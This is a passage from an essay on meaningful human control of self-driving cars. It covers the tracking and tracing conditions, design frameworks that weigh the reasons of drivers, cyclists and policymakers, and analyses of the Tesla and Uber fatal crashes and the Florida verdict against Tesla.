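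This answer is hard to apply to the cases that divide Nyholm and Smids from the supporters of "naughty software". A car that stays at 50 mph while everyone else does 60 obeys the law but not the local convention. Someone who thinks the law should always take priority will say that this car tracks the relevant reasons, and someone who gives more weight to keeping up with traffic may say that it doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who share their theory can disagree in this way, because deciding which reasons are relevant is already a moral judgment. So a regulator has to settle a dispute about speeding before she can apply the tracking condition to it.

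It is also unclear how the two conditions account for pedestrians. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise their view, they refer to the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system, and a pedestrian does neither. Elsewhere they include legislators and policy-makers, so a pedestrian's interests can influence the car through traffic law. But if the law doesn't account for her interests, a car might satisfy the tracking condition without accounting for them either. CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control* summarises an article in which the philosopher Scott Robbins asks which humans count, and whether designers, operators, governments and the people subject to a system each have the control they need. He also asks what they are supposed to control, since a person could control a system's training data without controlling its outputs.

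Even people who agree about whose reasons count may find that those reasons don't settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, considers this a serious gap in the theory. He uses Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are hardly exactly equal in value. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should decide it, and for many people it wouldn't.

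A driverless taxi could face a small version of this choice when one route is quick but follows a noisy street and another is slower but more scenic. Kozlovski discusses two ways to handle such cases. The designers could arbitrarily adopt a more precise standard, such as defining a good route as the fastest one. Or a person could commit herself to one option, which the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks can create a new reason to choose it. A taxi presumably can't commit itself in this way, so a passenger or the company would have to.

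The gap seems less serious for driving than Kozlovski suggests. A human driver who picks the scenic route has guidance control even if her reasons also allowed the fast one. Similarly, the car only needs to stay within the options the reasons allow, and to change its choice when they change, for instance when an accident blocks one route. The problem matters more when the choice affects other people. If safety and convenience don't clearly determine how long a car should wait behind a cyclist before passing, somebody still has to choose a waiting time for the whole fleet and should be prepared to defend it.

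### How much responsiveness is enough

No car responds correctly every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system should track the relevant reasons often enough, and that people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They think a care robot should be more sensitive to signs of distress than a shop robot. They don't propose a threshold for cars.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory can't supply one either. It requires a mechanism that recognises reasons in many circumstances and acts on them in at least some. This is a sensible standard for blaming a person. The driver who went past the stranger is blameworthy because he could recognise a reason to stop and would have acted on a stronger one. But a car that stopped for pedestrians only in some circumstances would be dangerous. Because a car, unlike a person, can't be at fault for failing to respond to a reason, engineers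 need a much stricter standard and have to find it elsewhere.

Suppose a fleet encounters pedestrians 10 million times a year. If its cars respond correctly 99.9% of the time, they fail 10,000 times. At 99.999%, they fail 100 times, and most of those failures may do no harm. It would be strange if the fleet went from completely out of human control to completely under control at some exact figure. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science (2026)*, which adapts the theory to scientific research, remarks that it isn't clear whether the original account is all-or-nothing. Treating control as a matter of degree seems more natural and would fit the idea that better brakes or maps can improve control, but the theory would then have to explain how much responsibility a given amount of control supports.

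In the mirror crash, the company's car didn't respond to the man at all, though it recognised pedestrians very reliably in general and so probably passed any reasonable threshold. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still kill someone in a way that nobody controlled. Tracing doesn't remove the difficulty, because the engineers understood the car's general abilities but had no particular reason to expect trouble with mirrors.

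In their work on AI agents, Baum and colleagues argue that people who set a system's instructions in advance owe others an answer for what it does, even if they aren't at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. In the mirror case, somebody at the company would have to explain to the widow why it released the car and what precautions it took. This seems right, and it goes further than strict liability, which the company could satisfy by sending her money. It still doesn't make anyone blameworthy, so Matthias's original gap remains, though it becomes easier to accept.

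### One person in a large company

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, even in a company with thousands of employees. A junior tester, for example, might know that the car often misses pedestrians at dusk and that people would be angry with her if she kept quiet. She reports the problem, but her managers release the car without reading her report. The company seems to satisfy the tracing condition, because she understands the car's abilities and her own responsibility. Yet she had no power to stop the release, and it would be unfair to blame her for what followed.

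Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably reject this result, since they want people who are able to prevent bad outcomes. Kozlovski also interprets tracing as requiring that the responsible person has suitable training and can in practice act on her responsibility. He says a company doesn't achieve this by arbitrarily naming a safety driver or a software engineer. The definition would be better if it included these requirements. Otherwise a company could appoint someone who understands the cars and accepts the blame but has no authority, which would make that person a moral crumple zone.

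The condition may also require too much. Perhaps no single person understands a modern self-driving car, because one team works on the cameras, another on braking and another on maps. Whether anyone does depends on what "understand" means. Kozlovski notes that it could mean knowing how the system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of how it works inside. The theory, he adds, is deliberately vague about this so that it can suit different technologies. For cars, the first meaning seems closer to what responsibility requires. A safety director can know when a car is likely to fail to detect a pedestrian without being able to read its neural network, much as a dog trainer can know when a dog is likely to bite without knowing any neuroscience. Knowing how the car works inside would still help her predict failures that nobody has yet seen.

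Another approach is to hold a group responsible instead of one person. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) (2025)*, a paper on military robots, suggests that collective responsibility could help with responsibility gaps. A car company's camera, braking and safety teams might together know enough to foresee a crash that none of them could foresee alone. Making them jointly responsible gives them a reason to share what they know, but it can also let each person assume that someone else will act, as happened in the low-sun case. A company could reduce both the division of knowledge and the risk of inaction by making the teams share their findings with one director who has the authority to keep the cars off the road.

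### Veluwenkamp's ambiguity

Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, and on a standard account it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. A passenger who wants her taxi to hurry because she believes her flight leaves at six has a motivating reason. If the flight actually leaves at nine, she lacks the corresponding normative reason.

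Supporters of the theory have often described the reasons that a car should track as intentions, plans or goals, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, and he bases his argument on Fischer and Ravizza. Their theory is supposed to explain why a person with an irresistible addiction lacks control. She has motivating reasons, since a strong desire for the drug leads her to take it, but she can't respond to facts such as the damage it does to her life. Guidance control must therefore involve normative reasons, and if it is to support the tracking condition, that condition must involve them too.

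This argument is strong, but the repair creates a new problem. Some supporters of the theory use tracking to work out who is responsible, by asking whose reasons the car follows. A wish to hurry belongs to a particular passenger, but a child about to run into the road gives the passenger, the engineer and the legislator the same reason to want the car to brake, so we can't use that reason to work out which of them is in control. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way.

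Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Supporters could reject those moral theories, which would make their account of control depend on a controversial claim about ethics. They could return to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing, which he prefers.

Kozlovski doubts that a car should respond only to normative reasons. He agrees that it should refuse if a passenger tells it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But he imagines a gambling addict who tells her car to take her to a casino, where she will lose the money for her child's college. She has strong reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One proposal he discusses would give a car explicit moral limits, so that it would stay off lawns except in an emergency and never judge a passenger's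 choice of destination.

Veluwenkamp could reply that other reasons matter besides the gambler's. An adult's request to go somewhere is itself a reason to take her, and there are good reasons not to let car companies decide which trips their customers may make. A human taxi driver who disapproves of gambling would usually drive her to the casino too. This reply still requires the car to respond to normative reasons, but it makes those reasons harder to program, because designers have to separate what a passenger ought to do from what her car ought to do for her.

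This choice determines whether the taxis that speed past the school meet the tracking condition. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, they meet it, because they do what the managers want. If it concerns normative reasons, they don't, because the children's safety is a far better reason to slow down than any the managers have for speeding. The managers are to blame either way. On Veluwenkamp's reading, people can therefore be fully responsible for cars that aren't under meaningful human control. This fits awkwardly with the concept's purpose, which was to describe the control that responsibility requires. That reading is still probably the better one, since few parents at the school would accept that those taxis meet the standard.

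## Turning the two conditions into design requirements

An instruction to "respond to the relevant moral reasons" is harder for an engineer to implement than one to slow a taxi to 25 mph near a school, because she first needs to know which reasons are relevant, whose they are, and what the car should do when they conflict. In 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to answer these questions for the tracking condition, using dual-mode vehicles as their example. They treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent, which suits engineers because they usually have to decide which of two designs is better.

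### Michon's three levels of driving

The starting point is John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides the driver's task into three levels. At the strategic level, the driver plans the trip, for instance by deciding to go home on the freeway. At the tactical level she chooses manoeuvres, such as overtaking a van, and at the operational level she steers, brakes and accelerates. The higher levels constrain the lower ones. If she plans to leave at the next exit, she has to move into the right lane, and to do that she has to steer right.

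Mecacci and Santoni de Sio derive from this model a notion of control that they consider too weak. A car is under a person's control to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations, and she loses control when it no longer responds to any of them. Someone who enters an address and then stops paying attention would still be in control, because the car is carrying out her plan, even if she has no idea how it will deal with a closed lane. The notion also applies to machines as well as people. Software that turns the steering wheel has operational control in Michon's sense, but nobody can hold the software responsible for a crash.

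Michon's three levels also describe only one driver's reasoning. They leave out the legislators, road designers and engineers who influence what an automated car does, often years before the trip.

### From meaning to brake to obeying the law

Philosophers of action have long studied how one piece of behaviour can have several explanations. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished opening a door intentionally, entering an apartment with the intention of stealing, and intending to go to the movies tonight without having done anything yet. These intentions differ in how close they are to action. Michael Bratman later examined intentions for the future, which belong to larger plans and help people coordinate their actions over time and with others. Someone who plans to visit her sister on Saturday doesn't reconsider every hour, and she avoids plans that clash with the visit. Joseph Raz counted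 rules and norms as reasons too, because they organise people's more immediate intentions much as plans do.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put all of these reasons on one scale. Proximal reasons, such as meaning to brake, are close to what the car does, and distal reasons, such as a travel plan or a traffic law, are further from it. The scale is continuous, so the rows below are only examples.

| Reason, from proximal to distal | Who typically holds it |
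| --- | --- |
| Meaning to brake or steer right | The driver |
| Meaning to overtake the van ahead | The driver |
| Planning to get home safely tonight | The driver or passenger |
| A speed limit, or a duty to help crash victims | The legislature or society |

Distance on the scale depends on time and complexity. A plan to go home usually comes before the turns and lane changes that carry it out, and it affects the car only through them. Only the order matters, so a delay doesn't change an intention's place on the scale. If someone on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, intending to avoid a crater is still more proximal than planning to reach a hill, however late the commands arrive.

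A person can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones. A train passenger plans to arrive by nine but has no opinion about when the train should brake, and the same is true of a passenger in a driverless taxi. On this account, the taxi passenger can share control of the taxi without operating it, along with the engineers and legislators whose reasons its behavior also reflects.

### Two rules for conflicting reasons

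To show how designers could use the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple procedure:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Suppose a woman is manually driving a dual-mode car home on a road with a 50 mph limit. She wants to be home by seven, which would require driving at 60, so she presses the accelerator. The first rule excludes her intention to go faster than 50 because it conflicts with the speed limit, which is more distal. It also excludes her plan to be home by seven, because she can't do that legally. Her intentions to steer, change lanes and drive at any speed up to 50 remain, and the second rule requires the car to follow them instead of choosing a lane or speed for her. The result is much like the speed limiter that Nyholm and Smids recommend.

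Now suppose she has turned on a system that needs supervision, set it to 50, let go of the wheel and fallen asleep. If the car continues at 50, it does what she last told it to. But this conflicts with her plan to get home safely and with the law that requires her to watch the road, so the first rule excludes it. She has no new proximal intentions to follow, so the car has to act directly on the distal reasons by sounding an alarm and, if she doesn't wake up, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

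Many ordinary cars would fail this second case, though they respond perfectly to the pedals and the wheel. Baum and colleagues similarly note that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this failure a control gap, a term Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use differently. The driver has stopped carrying out her general plan herself, and nobody has designed the car to do it for her. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find such a gap in the 2016 crash with the white truck.

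In their own, more uncomfortable example, John is on his way home late at night, with the automation on, when his car reaches the scene of an accident. He knows he should help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. This is correct under the two rules, because the legal duty to rescue people is more distal than John's plan to go home.

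### What a different priority would change

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say their rules favour safety over individual freedom, and that other rules could give some proximal reasons priority instead. They don't advocate cars like John's. The table compares their procedure with the opposite extreme, in which the car always follows the driver's latest instruction. The last case in the table is the fallen branch from Nyholm and Smids.

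| Situation | More distal reason wins | Driver's latest instruction wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver tries to exceed the limit | The car stays at 50 | The car speeds up |
| The driver sets the speed and falls asleep | The car warns her, then stops | The car continues at 50 |
| John tries to drive past the victims | The car pulls over | The car drives on |
| A branch blocks the lane, and the only way around crosses a double line | The car waits | The car crosses if she steers across |

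Hardly anyone would choose the same column in every row. Most people would probably stop the car with the sleeping driver but let an attentive driver go around the branch. A rule that lets the driver decide unless she endangers someone would give both results. It would also let John drive on, unless leaving the victims without help counts as endangering them.

The main weakness of the procedure is that a more distal norm or plan isn't necessarily more important. A minor traffic rule is more distal than a father's plan to get his injured child to hospital, yet many people would think the child matters more. If saving a life also counts as a distal norm, then two norms at about the same distance conflict, and the procedure gives no way to choose between them. The procedure also gives an odd result for Kozlovski's gambling addict. Her plan to pay for her child's college is presumably more distal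 than her plan to visit the casino tonight, so the car should refuse to take her there, which Kozlovski thought a car shouldn't do.

The scale is still useful without the rules. It makes designers list the people whose reasons might matter and notice whose reasons a car does not respond to. Which reasons should take priority remains a moral and political question, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people and policy-makers may answer it differently.

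### Why more automation can mean more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more meaningful human control, provided that engineers design it to respond to the relevant reasons. In the case of the sleeping driver, an old car without automation responds to every movement of her hands and feet, but does nothing to get her home safely once she is asleep. A car that can notice she is asleep and stop safely is more automated, and it responds better to what she and other people on the road want.

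That condition matters because a car with excellent automation that ignored speed limits would be a step backward. John's car gives the legislature more control over what happens at the roadside, but gives John less. Better tracking also doesn't guarantee tracing, because the engineers might add a feature so complicated that nobody understands when it will act.

Another objection is that a car can't recognise reasons at all. To see that John's plan conflicts with a duty to help, it would apparently have to understand what a plan, a duty and an injured person are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the car itself doesn't need this understanding, because tracking is a property of the whole system, which includes people, roads and institutions as well as the car. For example, a city council has reasons for setting a low speed limit near a school, and a speed limiter can apply that limit without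 understanding them. If the council lowers the limit and somebody updates the map, the cars slow down, so the system as a whole responds to the council's reasons.

The reply works well for reasons that somebody anticipated. It is less convincing for situations that no council or engineer has considered, such as a police officer waving cars across a lawn, away from a gas leak. Someone or something in the system then has to recognise the reason on the spot. In a partly automated car that may be the driver, if she is awake, but a driverless taxi would need either better software or a remote operator who can respond in time.

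### Four properties that engineers can check

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale deals mainly with tracking. *Meaningful human control*, by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), covers both conditions. The Delft group, which includes engineers, designers and philosophers, proposes four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. One example is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself but that the driver must supervise constantly. The maker advertises the car's autonomous features, and the car doesn't monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

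They begin with a "moral operational design domain." Engineers already use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system can work, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which it ought to work. For example, a self-driving taxi may be able to drive down a narrow street while children are leaving school, but the company and the city may decide that it shouldn't. Engineers can enforce some of these limits with geofencing, which keeps a vehicle out of an area marked on its map. An inspector could check this property by comparing a month of trip records with the agreed limits.

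This is easiest when the limit is a place or a time, and much harder when it is a rule such as "don't intimidate cyclists." Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, so they want people to decide when a system should depart from them. People also have to decide where the boundaries lie, and the residents of the narrow street may disagree with the company.

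People and machines also need compatible pictures of the situation. If the driver thinks the car is steering but the car has handed the steering back to her, nobody is steering. Engineers could test for this by pausing a simulator at random moments, asking drivers who is in control and what the car will do next, and comparing their answers with the car's records. The car also needs an adequate picture of people. Designers have to decide whether it should register only a pedestrian's position and movement, or also her height, age and intentions. A car that can estimate age might better predict that a child will run into the road, but it could also make the kind of choice Lin warned about, between a girl and her grandmother.

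The requirement that bears most directly on drivers concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work by Flemisch and others, and it amounts to two inequalities:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over a task they aren't able to perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. The driver in their example has full authority, because she can take the wheel whenever she likes. But if the alarm sounds a second before a collision, she isn't able to prevent it, and it is unfair to hold her responsible. A company could measure how long drivers need to take over safely. If one in ten needs more than eight seconds and the car gives six seconds of warning, the company should give an earlier warning, make the car stop by itself, or accept responsibility for those crashes. George and colleagues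 tested drivers in a simulator partly to develop methods for checks like this.

The inequalities don't set the share of drivers who must be able to cope, so a company has to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of other people. If eight seconds is enough for 90% of drivers, the company could call the car safe for a typical driver, or it could design for the slowest 1%, with some loss of convenience.

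The last property links what the system does to people who know they are responsible for it. An engineer who decides how much space a car leaves when it passes a cyclist should realise at the time that she is making a moral decision. If a car later hits a cyclist, investigators should be able to find that decision, who made it and why. A regulator could test this before any crash by picking an incident of hard braking at random and asking the company to identify the human decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise that this property demands more than the original tracing condition. A company might meet that condition by employing a suitable person and still be unable to say which of its 500 engineers approved the passing distance.

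Someone would still have to settle which decisions are important enough to record, since nobody can document the moral significance of every line of code.

These properties are more concrete than tracking and tracing, and a car that completely lacked one of them would be easy to criticise. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call them necessary but not sufficient, and do not say how much of each is enough.

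### Who can change the car, and how

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, is more interested in how control improves or deteriorates after a system enters service. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, compares work on weapons, cars and healthcare and proposes a framework for any autonomous system. Applied to a car, it has three layers:

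- The car itself, its user, and any remote supervisor.
- The designers and manufacturer, the people who train users, and the surrounding traffic.
- Government, regulators and society.

People in the outer layers mostly influence the car through the inner ones. Calvert calls it distal updating when somebody deliberately changes the system from outside, for example with new software, better training or a new law. California's order barring Waymo's cars from freeways is one such change. Proximal updating happens through experience, as when a driver learns what her car can do or when software learns, as some does.

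Calvert generally treats experience as a way for people to gain control. A driver who discovers that her car brakes late behind motorcycles does gain control. But drivers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience, like the one who trusted her camera in low sun after three months without trouble. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention that drivers may speed when they have intelligent steering assistance. A company that relies on proximal updating should therefore check what its customers have learned.

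To apply the framework, a design team would first list the parts of the system and sort them by how close they are to the car. It would then identify the people and machines that can operate the car directly, followed by those that can influence it from further away. Next, it would trace the chain of control from each person to the car, checking whether that person has the necessary knowledge and ability and what happens if they fail. Finally, it would examine how the car responds to human reasons.

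Calvert also includes redundancy, which wasn't part of the original theory. If the sleeping driver doesn't respond to an alarm, a remote supervisor might be able to stop the car, and if the connection fails, the car could stop by itself. Backups like these probably improve safety more than assigning blame more clearly would. But they cost money, and someone has to decide which failures are serious enough to justify them.

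The framework is strongest on tracing, because it shows who could have acted and through whom. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture and that each system's designers must define and validate the reasons the system should follow. He wants the designers to involve a wide range of people. That would include cyclists and pedestrians, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary left out, but it doesn't settle what to do if they and the drivers want different things.

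### Building reasons into an overtaking manoeuvre

Lucas Suryana, Calvert and other Delft researchers have tried to write such reasons down in a form that a car's software can use. Their usual example is a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where the opposite lane is empty but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The law is a reason to stay behind the cyclist, and the driver's wish to get to work is a reason to overtake. The cyclist may dislike both being passed closely and being followed for a long time.

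*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with 18 experts to identify thirteen kinds of reasons that a car should consider, including safety, legal compliance, fairness and comfort. The paper proposes that safety come first and that a car may depart from a traffic rule in a limited way when strict obedience would undermine other important values. This is more permissive than the two-rule procedure, under which the car would have to stay behind the cyclist.

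Their classification also complicates the scale of reasons, because efficiency can be strategic, as when a passenger wants the fastest route, or tactical, as when a car avoids holding up traffic. If a reason's place on the scale depends on its description, a designer could change which reason takes priority by describing one differently.

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's supervision algorithm. At every moment, the algorithm gives a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist each a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the car fully satisfies that person's reason. The formulas below use metres and seconds.

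| Whose reason | The score is 1 while | Otherwise it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the road | e^(−0.2x), where x is the distance over the centre line |
| Driver | The car has spent less than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, or is further away | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is that time |
| Cyclist (safety) | The car is more than 8 metres away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)), where d is the distance |
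| Cyclist (comfort) | The car has spent less than 5 seconds within 8 metres, or is further away | e^(−0.2(t − 5)), where t is that time |

The cyclist's total score is her safety score multiplied by her comfort score. The algorithm then applies one test:

If min(policymaker, driver, cyclist) < 0.7, look for a new path.

The planning software normally gives a very high penalty to any path that breaks a traffic rule. When the test calls for a new path, the software can temporarily lower that penalty so that crossing the line becomes an option. In the simulation, a car without the algorithm stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the algorithm, the car looked for a new path after 11.5 seconds because the driver had waited too long, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

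Choosing the numbers involves several moral judgments. Each formula reaches 0.7 when the car is about 1.8 metres or seconds past the relevant limit. A car can therefore be almost 1.8 metres over the centre line before the policymaker's score triggers the test, although a police officer would probably say it broke the law as soon as it crossed. The driver's impatience triggers the test after about 11.8 seconds of close following, which roughly matches the simulation. The cyclist's safety score falls below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, and is only 0.27 at 1.5 metres, so every overtake on a narrow road fails her test.

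The researchers based the distance and time limits on studies of cyclists and drivers, and they recommend learning better thresholds from human data. Such data could show when drivers become impatient, but not whether impatience after 12 seconds justifies crossing a double line. The algorithm only detects that somebody's score is too low. The researchers say it doesn't resolve the conflict or choose the best alternative.

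### Weighing one person's reasons against another's

A second framework from the same group compares the alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, consider four paths for a car behind a cyclist who is riding at 5 km/h. It can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each path T gets a score:

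S(T) = B × (w₁S₁(T) + w₂S₂(T) + w₃S₃(T))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ measure how well the path satisfies the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, averaged over the whole manoeuvre. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each person counts and add up to 1. The balance factor B penalises unequal weights. It is 1 if all three people count equally and 0 if anyone's weight is zero.

Some invented scores show how much the weights matter. For simplicity, the table has only two paths and leaves out B.

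| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtake | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The car should overtake if all three people have equal weights, but stay behind if the policymaker's weight is 0.7. The better choice changes when that weight passes 0.6, provided the other two people share the rest equally. Suryana and colleagues found similar sudden changes in their simulation.

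The balance factor, B, doesn't help with this choice because it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. With the second set of weights, B is about 0.25, which lowers the totals to 0.20 and 0.21 but leaves staying behind in first place. B can show that a set of weights is lopsided, and it prevents the car from ranking the paths if anyone's weight is zero. But if the cyclist's weight is 0.01, what happens to her will barely affect the ranking, whatever B is.

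In the researchers' simulation with equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. Suryana and colleagues don't recommend breaking the law on this basis, and they list the equal weights as a limitation. The result is also a reason to distrust averaging scores over time. Suppose a manoeuvre takes 20 seconds, and the cyclist's score is 0.27 for the one second when the car passes and 1 for the rest. Her average is 0.96, which looks excellent even though that one second may have been frightening or dangerous. A designer could use her lowest score instead, or exclude any path that passes too close. Either change would protect the cyclist better than slightly increasing the weight given to her score.

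Equal weights treat a few seconds of the driver's time as comparable with the cyclist's safety, so they are not neutral. Weights that put safety far ahead would be easier to defend, though someone would still have to decide how far. The formula's most useful feature is probably that it makes this decision visible. The researchers suggest that a regulator could use it to check a car's planned behaviour without seeing the company's source code, or work backwards from a manoeuvre to the weights that would explain it. If a fleet regularly passed close to cyclists, the regulator could ask the company to justify the priorities this implied.

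Whether this would work for a given car depends on how the car makes decisions. According to the 2025 article on scoring, the method suits both traditional planning software and systems that learn the whole driving task. But Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) say in *CARE-Drive* that the group's earlier methods need access to intermediate steps in the car's decision, and systems that go directly from camera images to driving actions don't provide them. For those systems, they propose changing the situation or the stated reasons and observing whether the decision changes.

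## What real crashes and laws show about control and blame

Engineers can examine a car's decisions in these ways before anyone gets hurt. After a crash, investigators work backwards from the harm to the decisions behind it. Their findings let us apply tracking and tracing to what people knew and did.

### The Tesla that drove under a truck

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S drove under the truck's trailer without braking, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, but it was a Level 2 system, so Brown still had to watch the road.

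The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to give way and that Brown had been inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the system let him disengage from driving for long periods. During the 37 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

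Santoni de Sio argues that tracing was weak because knowledge and responsibility lay with different people. A carmaker can know the limits of its system, and of the people who supervise it, yet pass all responsibility to customers through its terms and conditions. Customers may accept it while overestimating both the car and their own ability to take over. Brown may have had no proper training for this kind of driving, and the name "Autopilot" may have made him feel less responsible than he was. Santoni de Sio therefore doubts that he was fully to blame.

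Some of this is speculation about what Brown understood before he died. Santoni de Sio also mentions inexperience as a possible cause, but Brown had posted videos of his car in action, including one in which he credited Autopilot with avoiding a collision. Experience may have made him too confident. That would still fit the diagnosis, but a training course before purchase would seem less useful, since months of uneventful driving could undo its effect.

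Mecacci and Santoni de Sio look at tracking instead. In one sense the car tracked Brown's reasons very well. It would have stopped if he had braked in time, and it would have given him back the steering if he had turned the wheel. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to that more distal reason. It didn't detect the truck. It also failed to detect, well before the truck appeared, that he was in no state to step in, so it didn't slow down and stop at the side of the road. Autopilot at that time measured attention by the force on the steering wheel, and a brief touch was enough to stop the warnings.

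Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues described this kind of control gap in a 2019 article on automated vehicles. Their analysis is more useful to an engineer than the tracing diagnosis because it identifies a specific missing function. It is less useful to a judge because it doesn't distinguish careless drivers from careful ones. Every driver wants to arrive alive, so a car that does not respond to that wish is flawed in either case.

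### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was doing all the driving, while an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

According to the NTSB, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

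The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before reacting. They had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It would have hit her at less than 20 mph if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had responded instantly. So the car did track a human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid needless braking, but at the expense of the much more important reason to protect a pedestrian.

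The NTSB found that the immediate cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had no adequate way to deal with the complacency that supervising automation produces. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars. The agency also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

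In Calvert's later framework, designers follow the chain of control from each person to the car, a method that also works for analyzing past crashes.

| Who | What they could have done | What happened to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vasquez | Watched the road and braked | She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation |
| Uber | Let the car brake at once, kept a second operator, checked the videos | Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges in 2019, and the company settled with relatives |
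| Arizona | Supervised the tests more closely | Its governor suspended Uber's testing after the crash |

Vasquez is the only person a court punished, and she partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. But the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and Vasquez knew that watching the road was her job. Her conviction doesn't look like the false labelling that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin feared.

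The people at Uber who removed the second operator and delayed the brakes had more influence than the remaining operator over whether a distracted employee would kill someone, and they had months to think about it. This matters under the tracing condition because the engineers understood the one-second delay, while the operator was responsible for acting during it. Criminal law has difficulty with this division because each decision may have looked defensible to the person who made it.

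### Two-thirds and one-third in Florida

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was clearly at fault. The facts come from 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American site Electrek. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

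The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It awarded about $243 million from Tesla, of which about $43 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for. On the scale of reasons, the car responded to the most proximal one, the pressure of McGee's foot, although this conflicted with a stop sign and surely with his own wish not to kill anybody. The plaintiffs' argument is close to the idea of a moral operational design domain, since a car that can steer itself on a road perhaps shouldn't do so if it can't stop where the road ends.

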